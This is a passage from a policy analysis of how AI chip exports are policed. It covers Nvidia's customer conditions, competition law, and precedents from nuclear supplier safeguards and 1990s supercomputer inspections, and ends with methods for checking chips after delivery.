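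Because the requirement is unwritten, an operator that loses an order over it has no clause to cite and may be unable to prove that the requirement was the reason. Nvidia would also have trouble suing over an oral promise, because written supply contracts often state that they contain the whole agreement, but it can decline the next order instead. Keeping the rule unwritten also gives Chinese regulators less to act on, which may be part of its appeal.

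A percentage doesn't limit the amount of computing power either. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's requirement, although that is about 65 times what the BIS rule allows at one data centre without a licence. For an operator with one data centre, Nvidia's requirement allows fewer chips than the BIS limit only if the operator has fewer than about 1,545 H100s (49 percent of 1,545 is 757, the BIS limit). The BIS rule has therefore made the 51 percent requirement largely redundant for big operators outside the United States.

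Nvidia's figure resembles the 50 percent test in BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, but BIS applies its test to one tenant in one data centre, while Nvidia apparently applies its figure to the operator's whole business. An operator with ten equal sites could fill one with a single Chinese company and still have 90 percent of its capacity for other customers.

A one-page document could fix most of this by setting out the unit, the period, the definition of a Chinese company and a way to appeal. Anthropic, which sells access to models, did something similar in September 2025, when it barred companies more than 50 percent owned by companies from places it doesn't serve, including China.

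### What the seller knows and controls

The first argument for letting Nvidia police its customers is that it can act quickly. According to the *Financial Times*'s sources, the company introduced the 51 percent requirement in the summer, months before BIS acted on remote access. It needed no statute or comment period, and a new team can change the conditions as smugglers change their methods.

Nvidia also controls access to hardware that buyers badly want. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". He said this on the day of the announcement, before Nvidia had named any penalty. BIS would struggle to get cooperation that quickly from companies in a country where it has few staff.

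Nvidia's knowledge of its customers has gaps, which weakens any argument based on it. The company knows who orders its chips directly, and its staff can visit sites and ask about uninstalled equipment. But Huang told the Senate that the company was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from media reports. When Bloomberg found Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre, it was the server maker Gigabyte that confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Nvidia's sales records would be more useful if combined with those of server makers and customs officers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips so that his government can help prevent unauthorised re-exports.

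### Policing sales that bring in revenue

Nvidia earns the same from a server whether it stays in Singapore or is smuggled to Shanghai. A rack of its B300 processors sells for about $600,000 internationally and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar. The extra $2.2 million would go to smugglers and middlemen, so Nvidia has no special reason to prefer a dishonest buyer, but looking closely at any buyer can only lose it a sale.

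The cost is small while other customers are queuing for chips. It would grow if supply caught up with demand, and Nvidia would then have the strongest reason to overlook warning signs. The July list and the 51 percent requirement came during a shortage, so they are weak evidence of how strict Nvidia would be in a slump.

Critics can find much to fault in Nvidia's record before 2026. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Senator Mike Rounds said that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed that same month, and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the next month. This sequence suggests that government attention was at least part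 of the reason Nvidia acted.

The company also lobbied against duties like those it now imposes. In January 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the H200 terms that a requirement to know cloud customers before shipping was a deal-killer, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Officials wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed for a threshold in the tens of thousands. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had also said in 2025 that the location checks in a proposed chip security bill were impossible to build and that their results would be easy to fake. Fleet Intelligence may fall short of what the bill required, but it weakens the claim that location checks were impossible to build.

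A company can miss a smuggler while acting in good faith. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have evaded Nvidia even if the company did everything it could within the law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was less forgiving and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

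Nvidia has announced that on 17 November its board set up a committee of three directors to oversee export compliance, with outside experts to advise it. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and the chief executive. These changes should help, provided that the people who decide whether a customer has broken a condition don't also depend on selling to it, as the sales teams who reportedly apply the 51 percent requirement do.

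### The burden on smaller clouds

The 51 percent requirement hurts a neocloud in Singapore far more than it hurts Microsoft, which already has customers around the world. One Singapore provider said it had become hard to find enough international customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", according to TechRadar. A small operator that can't fill its data centre without Chinese tenants may have to leave chips idle or sell itself to a larger rival.

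The Fleet Intelligence requirement applies only to neoclouds from outside the United States, so it exempts Amazon, Microsoft and American neoclouds such as CoreWeave. This makes some sense, since most recent diversion cases involved smaller companies in Asia. But a chip in an American company's Malaysian data centre is as easy to remove as one in a foreign neocloud's data centre next door. Rudometkin worried about "vilifying an entire region" when his honest customers had already passed background checks.

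Compliance also gives Nvidia information about companies that depend on it. The software sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and companies might have to show Nvidia who their customers are to prove their customer mix. Nvidia competes with these companies in cloud services and has invested in CoreWeave, another rival that might benefit from the information. An auditor like the one in the Jakarta clause could check the percentage without giving Nvidia the customers' names.

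### What competition law allows

American antitrust law leaves a manufacturer fairly free to choose its customers. In a 1919 case involving the soap maker Colgate, the Supreme Court said a company may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, so long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. If the buyer promises to follow the seller's rules, the promise is an agreement, and courts usually judge a limit on whom the buyer may sell to by its effect on competition. Nvidia could defend its conditions as protection against export violations. That defence would look much weaker if Nvidia enforced the 51 percent requirement against clouds that also bought AMD chips and excused those that didn't. No evidence has emerged that it does, though such favouritism would be easy to hide if the rule were unwritten. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American antitrust officials were looking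 into whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used rivals' chips, and Nvidia said that it won on merit.

A Singapore operator would struggle to bring such a case in the United States, because a 1982 statute excludes most purely foreign harm from American antitrust law. Singapore's own competition law exempts most agreements between a supplier and its buyer but forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. EU law has a similar rule on dominance and also forbids a dominant supplier from putting some customers at a disadvantage by treating equivalent deals differently. Nvidia couldn't defend the 51 percent requirement by saying that American law compelled it, because no American rule uses that test.

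In China the risk is more immediate. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the Chinese competition regulator made it promise to supply the Chinese market on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke competition law. It is doubtful that the Mellanox promise protects a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, but the regulator could add such a company's complaint to its open case.

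Joint action by chip sellers would be riskier than anything Nvidia does alone. In the 1930s American dress designers agreed to boycott shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941 and held that the wrongfulness of copying was no defence. If Nvidia and AMD agreed on a common no-sell list, they could face the same objection, however good their reasons. It would be much safer for the government to compile the list and for each company to apply it separately.

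### Terms at other companies, and the pull of rival chips

The standard terms of AMD, the server maker Dell and Amazon's cloud business all require customers to comply with export law. Those terms forbid illegal sales and uses, but they don't cap a customer's Chinese business. An operator that won't accept Nvidia's percentage cap could therefore try to buy from AMD. AMD's best accelerators are also under American export controls, so the operator would escape Nvidia's cap but still face the BIS limit.

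In a statement to House committees on 1 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that restricting American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and develop competing standards. He compared the danger to what happened with 5G networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead to China. He accepted that some sales should still be refused on national security grounds. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* prints the statement in full.

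The argument is weak in the short run, since Huawei can't yet meet demand in China and a rejected operator in Malaysia would probably wait a long time for Huawei's accelerators. It is more persuasive over five or ten years, because an operator that has lost its supply once, for reasons nobody would put in writing, has good cause to pay for a second source. Nvidia responded to the 51 percent story by saying that American policy encourages clouds to "win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with telling them how much of that business can be Chinese.

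## How buyers of nuclear material and supercomputers came under inspection

Nvidia's site checks depend on the customer wanting more chips. Buyers of uranium, and for a time buyers of supercomputers, had to agree in writing to outside inspection before delivery. The nuclear conditions have lasted about half a century. Supercomputers resemble AI hardware far more than uranium does, but the conditions on their sale, which began in 1984, were much weaker by 1999.

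### Conditions of supply for nuclear goods

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, published the group's first guidelines in 1978. The group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* describes the guidelines as "sets of conditions of supply".

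Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2007), a supplier should sell listed items only if the buyer's government formally excludes uses that would result in "any nuclear explosive device". This applies whatever the device's purpose, so a buyer can't use India's excuse. The buyer must also guard the material against theft ("physical protection") and accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Since 1992 suppliers have generally required safeguards on all the nuclear material in the buyer's country, including material they didn't supply.

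The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines Part 1* also requires a buyer that wants to pass on a listed item to first get the same assurances from the next recipient. These retransfer controls apply to transfers to any state, including those that already have nuclear weapons.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its terms for the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make bomb material. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011), the buyer must be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it. The guidelines' text, included in a 2012 volume from the Turkish think tank EDAM, also requires the buyer to sign an agreement with the supplier's government that includes "effective safeguards in perpetuity".

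The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty. Each member writes them into its own export law, and members have made exceptions. In 2008, after the United States pressed for it, the group exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear material. Pakistan doesn't meet that requirement either, but China has continued to build reactors there and says its earlier agreements allow this work.

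### American 123 agreements and the inspectors who check them

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act bars American companies from exporting reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until its government has signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. The partner normally has to promise the following:

- to keep safeguards on the supplied material and equipment for as long as it has them, even if the agreement ends;
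- to use them for no explosive or other military purpose;
- to protect them physically;
- to get American consent before sending them to another country;
- to get American consent before enriching the material or reprocessing used fuel, which separates out the plutonium;
- to return them on request if it explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.

The promises also cover plutonium that forms in an American reactor or in American fuel. South Korea has wanted for decades to reprocess used fuel covered by these terms, but has needed American consent. The United Arab Emirates went further in its 2009 agreement and gave up enrichment and reprocessing at home.

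When an electricity company buys fuel, its government signs the 123 agreement and must make the promises binding on everyone in the country, including a later owner of the fuel. This avoids the privity problem that defeated Dunlop. The American exporter still needs a licence for the shipment, so the United States can also stop individual deliveries.

American officials visit some sites to check physical protection, but the IAEA does nearly all the inspecting. It covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The operator of each plant keeps records, and its government reports the totals to the agency. Inspectors then compare the records with the reports, weigh and measure samples of the material, and leave cameras and seals behind to watch it between visits. For each plant they work out a balance:

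Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With uranium the gap is rarely zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether it is too large to be an error. The same sum would work better for chips, because they can be counted exactly and measurement error could not explain a gap. If the Jakarta operator started the year with 4,000 H100s, received 800, sent 100 away for repair and could show an inspector only 4,690, then 10 chips would be missing.

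### Following Australian uranium through foreign factories

Australia has no nuclear power stations, so it exports the uranium it mines. It sells only to countries with which it has a treaty, and its treaties cover more than 40 countries and Taiwan. The treaties restrict the uranium to peaceful uses, which rules out bombs, submarine fuel and depleted-uranium shells. The buyer needs Australia's consent to send the uranium to a third country, enrich it to 20 percent or more, or reprocess it.

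These obligations must stay attached to the uranium as it moves between countries. A mine in South Australia may ship powdered ore concentrate to France, where a plant converts it into a gas. A plant in the Netherlands may enrich the gas, a third factory may turn it into fuel rods, and a power company in South Korea may burn them. Each plant mixes uranium from several countries. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) administers the treaties (*Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office Statement of Expectations*, 2026). It keeps accounts of the material that carries Australian obligations and compares them with its partners' reports.

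ASNO can't follow individual atoms, so it relies on two accounting rules. Under the equivalence rule, when Australian uranium is mixed with other uranium and can no longer be told apart, its obligations apply to an equal quantity of the same quality. The French plant can therefore receive 54 tonnes of Australian uranium, ship 54 tonnes from its existing stock the same day and label that shipment Australian. It may not substitute depleted uranium for natural uranium, or natural for enriched.

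The proportionality rule covers material that changes in processing. If 60 percent of what goes into a process is Australian, 60 percent of everything that comes out counts as Australian.

Suppose the Dutch plant enriches a batch of 54 tonnes with Australian obligations and 36 tonnes with Canadian ones. Natural uranium contains about 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors need. The plant produces 10 tonnes at 4.4 percent and leaves 80 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.25 percent. The uranium-235 balances:

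90 × 0.711% ≈ (10 × 4.4%) + (80 × 0.25%) ≈ 0.64 tonnes

| Material | Total | Australian share (60%) | Canadian share (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 90 tonnes | 54 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| Enriched uranium | 10 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 80 tonnes | 48 tonnes | 32 tonnes |
| Plutonium in the used fuel, at about 1 percent | 100 kg | 60 kg | 40 kg |

Most of the Australian tonnage ends up as depleted uranium that few people want, but the obligations on it still apply. The plutonium matters much more, because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, and by that measure the Australian share of this small batch would be enough for seven.

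Critics object that under the equivalence rule, atoms from an Australian mine could end up in a weapon while a civilian fuel rod carries the Australian label. The usual reply is that the weapon-maker gains nothing from the swap, because it gets no more or better uranium than it would have had anyway. That is true of the swap itself, but imported fuel can also free a country's own uranium for weapons, and no accounting rule prevents this. The same could happen with chips if licensed H200s took over a Chinese company's civilian work and freed its Huawei processors for the army.

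The accounts also depend on the buyer's willingness to report. When Australia negotiated a treaty with India, John Carlson, a former head of ASNO, warned Australia's parliament that India might not provide the reports needed to track the material. Australia still brought the treaty into force in 2015.

Equivalence would suit a data centre. An operator with 600 chips under conditions and 400 without could run a restricted tenant's work on any 400 of the 1,000 and still keep accurate accounts. Proportionality would fail once someone trained a model, because a legal condition can't usefully apply to 60 percent of a model. The owner can also copy the whole model at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium. A condition on models would therefore have to cover the entire model and every copy, much as the H200 rule's limit on sharing weights tries to do.

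### Supercomputers under guard

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the 1970s, and the US government soon worried that foreign buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons. In 1984 it negotiated a safeguard plan with Japan, the only other serious producer. Johnston (1998) judges in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. The machines were few and large, and they needed the manufacturer's help for years, so it was hard to get one secretly and keep it running. American companies still complained that Japan enforced the plan less strictly and won sales that they had to refuse.

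India wanted a two-processor Cray to forecast the monsoon. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, India settled for a weaker, single-processor model priced at $20 million. According to the Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the U.S. and Indian governments signed one agreement for the sale and another that set guidelines for future computer exports.

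*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) recounts that the Cray stood in a weather centre in New Delhi, under direct American security until 1994. A press article reposted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) describes how Indian aircraft engineers failed to get time on it. A later Cray sale to India collapsed, and India built its own supercomputers. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, told the article's reporter that this vindicated the American policy, since India had been forced to do the work itself. An American business lobbyist called the same episode a "horror story" for trade and for non-proliferation. Both views have merit, because the restrictions delayed India but also gave it a reason to become a producer that the United States could not inspect.

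Later buyers signed a standard text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* page reproduces a version from the 2000s. The buyer agreed to run only approved kinds of work, to keep the computer in a secure building and not to upgrade or move it without permission. Its security staff watched the system around the clock, approved each user and removed any program that broke the licence. They kept usage logs for at least two years. Citizens of six countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use the machine without American permission. US officials could arrive at short notice, read the logs and analyse the programs.

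The plan banned remote use unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had authorised it. It defined remote use as the ability to "create, load, or execute a program", which excluded people who only entered transactions into approved software, such as a bank's. The clause for the Jakarta operator makes nearly the same distinction. If BIS allowed remote users to run their own programs, each of their sites might have to sign its own addendum, according to the bureau's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

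Some supercomputer buyers had to accept a person who monitored how they used the machine. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee at China's national weather service, told The Next Platform that the US government required an American citizen to check the logs of a large IBM system there. Every three months he wrote a report that grouped the programs run on the system by user and type, and IBM passed it to the government. He never saw anything suspicious. His knowledge of weather software made him far better placed than a visiting official to notice a strange program. But he worked for the company that had sold the machine, and he acknowledged that nobody simulating a nuclear explosion would give the file a name that revealed it.

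The Hong Kong Observatory had to keep its Cray supercomputer behind a glass wall with cameras running day and night. One of its senior forecasters told Tech Monitor that he was not allowed to use the machine.

### A law that required a visit to every computer

From 1996 the United States let exporters ship many powerful computers without a licence to civilian buyers in 50 "tier 3" countries, which included China, India, Israel and Russia. The exporter had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. Several machines then reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. Congress responded with a defence act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. As the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes, exporters now had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries.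 (MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, was a forerunner of TPP.)

The same act required the Commerce Department to check every such computer after delivery, a process called post-shipment verification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first results in *Export Controls* (1999). Exporters had sent 390 of the computers to tier 3 countries in the law's first year, and Commerce had finished checking 104.

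| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| All others | 55 | 20 | 36% |

China accounts for most of the failure. It allowed no visits until it reached an arrangement with the United States in June 1998, and it refused to apply the arrangement to the 105 computers that had already arrived. Commerce told GAO that trying to see those machines would be futile. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. The US government is partly to blame for this, because it didn't require American exporters to get the certificate until February 1999.

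All 104 completed checks were favourable, but that record is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out a check that Commerce hadn't finished. According to that check, a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

The notification duty had more effect. Exporters gave notice of 938 sales in just over a year, and officials objected to 101 of them. Only 16 of those 101 ended in a licence. In some of the other cases, the exporter instead sold the customer a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS, which required no notice or visit.

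### What an inspector could find out

Two Commerce agents typically spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. At each site they noted the computer's serial number and address, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of a military owner. They also considered whether the security seemed too strict for an ordinary business, which could be suspicious.

The checks could establish that a computer was there, but in 2000 GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that, as usually carried out, they "do not verify computer end use". An agent can't tell what a computer ran last week by visiting it. The safeguard plans gave officials a right to the logs, but most of the computers in the 1998 programme shipped without a licence and so had no plan. Wide access made oversight harder. When Israeli universities wanted to share American computers over a network, a US official quoted in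 the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access".

A later audit covered all kinds of goods with military uses. From 2000 to 2002 Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and attached conditions to 99 percent of them, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). It checked 428, or about 6 percent. The auditors then visited or interviewed 25 of the foreign companies and found the following:

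- Only 5 had a copy of the licence conditions.
- Another 13 said they knew the conditions but had nothing in writing.
- In 9 cases the American officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them.

One Indian company, asked for its licence conditions, produced the sales contract. It had assumed that "conditions" meant the price and payment terms.

Agents rated 62 of the 428 checks favourable without having seen the item. They made 104 of their visits to the importer instead of the company that used the goods. For AI chips, the equivalent would be visiting the server maker's warehouse but not the data centre. About two-thirds of the agents who answered a survey said computers were among the easier items to inspect. An unfavourable result put a company on a watch list that exporters couldn't see. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with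 one of these checks.

The auditors recommended that exporters give users the conditions in writing. The EAR now require this, so a company that receives licensed H200s is less able to plead ignorance than the Indian importer was.

### How faster chips overtook the thresholds

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on strict safeguards for computers above 195 MTOPS, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*. By 1993 ordinary workstations had reached that speed, and the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. From 1996 companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users in tier 3 countries without a licence, and in July 1999 that limit rose to 12,300. A 1999 government review on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website forecast that companies would be selling single chips above 2,000 MTOPS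 within months.

The duty to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS stayed in force because only Congress could change it. Commerce warned that the visits would soon be impossible. GAO fairly replied that the department had no analysis to show when, but it was obvious that office computers would eventually pass the threshold and inspectors would have to visit them too.

Raising a threshold could also remove a safeguard. Officials had refused to let Cray sell a computer to a secret Israeli site because American staff could never enter it. When the supercomputer threshold rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine fell below it and no longer needed a security plan. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the sale then went ahead, although the site was still closed to American staff.

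### Trusted buyers in China

In 2007 BIS tried to spend less effort on well-known customers. Its Validated End-User programme, the forerunner of the one for data centres, let selected Chinese companies receive chip-making equipment and other goods without individual licences. In return they kept records, used the goods only for civilian work and agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS approved the first five companies that October.

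In the same month, the Chinese government forbade companies to host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission, so the five could no longer keep their promise on their own. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that the United States had no agreement with China on reviews under the programme and no finished procedure for conducting them. The American export-control officer in Beijing didn't know how a review would work. BIS had asked to conduct one, but the two governments had postponed it.

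BIS argued that it could use a 2004 agreement on ordinary checks. That agreement required a statement from the Chinese government for shipments, the kind of paperwork the programme was meant to remove, and some suppliers kept using licences to avoid it. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chip-making equipment or materials had received any through the programme. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the two governments had agreed on reviews. BIS disagreed, but GAO had the better argument, since BIS itself called the reviews critical.

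### How far AI chips resemble uranium and supercomputers

| | Nuclear material | Supercomputers in the 1990s | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | More than 1,300 under IAEA safeguards | Often one machine to a site | A limited number of very large data centres, and many small clusters |
| What inspectors can count | Weight and enrichment, even years later | Serial numbers | Serial numbers; past use only from logs |
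| Remote use | None | Banned unless authorised | The normal business of a cloud company |
| How fast it dates | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | A threshold lasted a few years | A chip lasts a few years; better algorithms also weaken thresholds |
| Supplier unity | 48 governments, with exceptions | United States and Japan | American law covers most leading chips, but not Huawei's supply in China |
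| Standing inspectorate | IAEA | None; visiting agents and embassy staff | None |

Large AI sites would require fewer visits than the 1998 experience suggests. Commerce struggled to visit 390 computers in 19 countries, whereas the Jakarta operator's 500 servers could stand in one hall. Small clusters would be harder to inspect than the 1998 computers were, because sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which could run in an ordinary office. Under a treaty that limited every cluster above that size, inspectors would have to find the undeclared ones.

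Uranium accounting is a good model for diversion terms, which keep chips at a site, but a poor one for safety terms, which govern what the chips do. Counting chips is easier than weighing uranium, but it shows less. An IAEA inspector who finds all the plutonium in its sealed store knows that nobody has put it in a bomb, whereas finding all 4,000 H100s in their racks shows only that nobody has taken them away. A barred laboratory may still have used them all year.

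The logs at the Chinese weather service are the closer precedent for monitoring use, but they worked under unusually favorable conditions. A weather service runs the same few programs every day, so an odd one stands out. A cloud operator has thousands of tenants running their own code, and a model for an army may train in the same way as a model for a bank. Software could sort a modern operator's billing records faster than Christidis sorted his logs, but it couldn't tell the two models apart.

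Technical progress also affects the two kinds of term differently. In the 1990s officials raised their thresholds as computers improved, which makes sense if the aim is to keep a rival a fixed distance behind. A safety threshold may have to fall as algorithms improve. BIS's limit of 12,000,000 TPP for restricted-country companies will equal fewer chips as each chip gets faster. Companies will press BIS to raise it, as computer makers did in the 1990s, and BIS will have to decide which of its aims the limit serves.

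Suppliers of AI chips look more united than nuclear suppliers because the foreign direct product rule puts nearly all the leading designs under American law. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group includes Russia and China, which share its interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. China has little reason to join a chip suppliers' group on American terms, because it is the main target of the American chip conditions and is funding a rival supply.

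An inspectorate need not be expensive. The IAEA's regular budget for verification is a little over €150 million a year, roughly the price of the Jakarta operator's servers. Political consent is harder to get, and the nuclear precedent is less helpful there than it seems. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises only volunteer some of their civilian sites, and the IAEA inspects a few of those. An agency for AI chips would have to begin with two of these five, the United States and China.

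## Checking AI chips after delivery

BIS officers visit some buyers of AI chips and Nvidia's staff visit others, but no agency inspects the chips the way the IAEA inspects uranium. Nvidia also now requires neoclouds outside the United States to run its monitoring software. A check can try to establish whether a chip is still at the buyer's site, who is using it, or what they are using it for. The methods closest to wide use mostly check location.

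| Method | Is the chip there? | Who is using it? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Yes, on that day | Only from records and interviews | Rarely |
| Signal-delay check | Roughly, while the chip is online | No | No |
| Cryptographic attestation | No, but it shows that the chip is genuine | No | No |
| Usage data from the servers | Only that the chip is running somewhere | No | A rough idea of the amount and type of work |
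| Billing and identity records | No | Yes, if the tenant told the truth | The amount of work and its stated purpose |
| Evaluator with access to code and models | No | The developer, but not everyone it works for | Yes, for the work the evaluator sees |

### Visits by officials and sales staff

BIS checks end use through pre-licence checks before shipment and post-shipment verifications after it. In a post-shipment verification, an officer finds the goods, compares their serial numbers with the export papers and asks the recipient how it uses the goods, much as Commerce agents did with computers in the 1990s. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the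 checks.

Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025. That is about 135 checks per officer a year, across every kind of controlled product. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2026) found that post-shipment checks cover less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, though this number may include jobs that the earlier figure left out. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for a large increase.

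| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The agency-wide figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, which puts the enforcement request lower, at about $255 million. Fiscal 2027 began in October without a settled budget. Federal funding runs out after 11 December, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators are discussing a temporary extension into late March. Such extensions normally keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so BIS probably can't hire most of the new staff before spring.

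Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to take part in inspections. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have a reason to want the next order. American prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived inspectors about which servers were on site, and *The New York Times* reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. It would help to send inspectors who earn nothing from the sale and to change them from one visit to the next.

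### How many chips an inspector has to find

An inspector doesn't need to see every chip. Suppose an operator should have 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. The inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each missing chip has a 3 percent chance of being on the inspector's list, so the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 10,000)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

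If only 10 chips are missing, the same check is much weaker:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

To have a 95 percent chance of noticing 10 missing chips, the inspector would have to check about 2,600, more than a quarter of the total. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal that an operator has sold a whole row of servers, but they can easily miss the loss of a single box. For most purposes this is acceptable, since 10 chips can't train a frontier model. But a smuggler who took 10 chips from each of 100 operators would have 1,000 chips.

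The arithmetic assumes that the inspector has a complete list of serial numbers, that the operator can't predict or influence which chips are chosen, and that the check always reveals a missing chip. It also doesn't account for chips usually coming eight to a server. Suppose someone has removed 13 of the operator's 1,250 servers, which held 104 chips. An inspector who saves time by choosing 38 servers and checking for all 304 of their chips has only about a 33 percent chance of noticing the theft. Checking for one chip in each of 300 different servers raises the chance to about 97 percent.

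Repeating a check also makes it more likely to detect missing chips. If 10 chips stay missing all year and the inspector draws a fresh sample of 300 every month, the chance of detection rises from 26 percent for a single check to about 97 percent over the year. No government could send people to every data centre each month, which is the best practical argument for doing some of the checking by software.

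Checking a sample of the chips in a data centre won't catch a buyer that never had a data centre. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally and sends them on to China. The company may have disappeared by the time an officer arrives, so BIS would do better to visit new and little-known buyers soon after delivery than to divide its visits evenly among all buyers.

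### What Fleet Intelligence sends, and to whom

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for spotting faulty or badly configured chips. It said at the time that its accelerators had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

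According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, an operator using the service installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on the server, its accelerators and the connections between them, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The data include power use, temperature, memory errors, software versions and how busy each chip is. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and an operator can save a sample of the output to see what data would be sent.

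For newer chips, the service also performs attestation, a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software. The chip measures its software and settings and signs the result with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. A second Nvidia service compares the signed measurements with the expected values for that version and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

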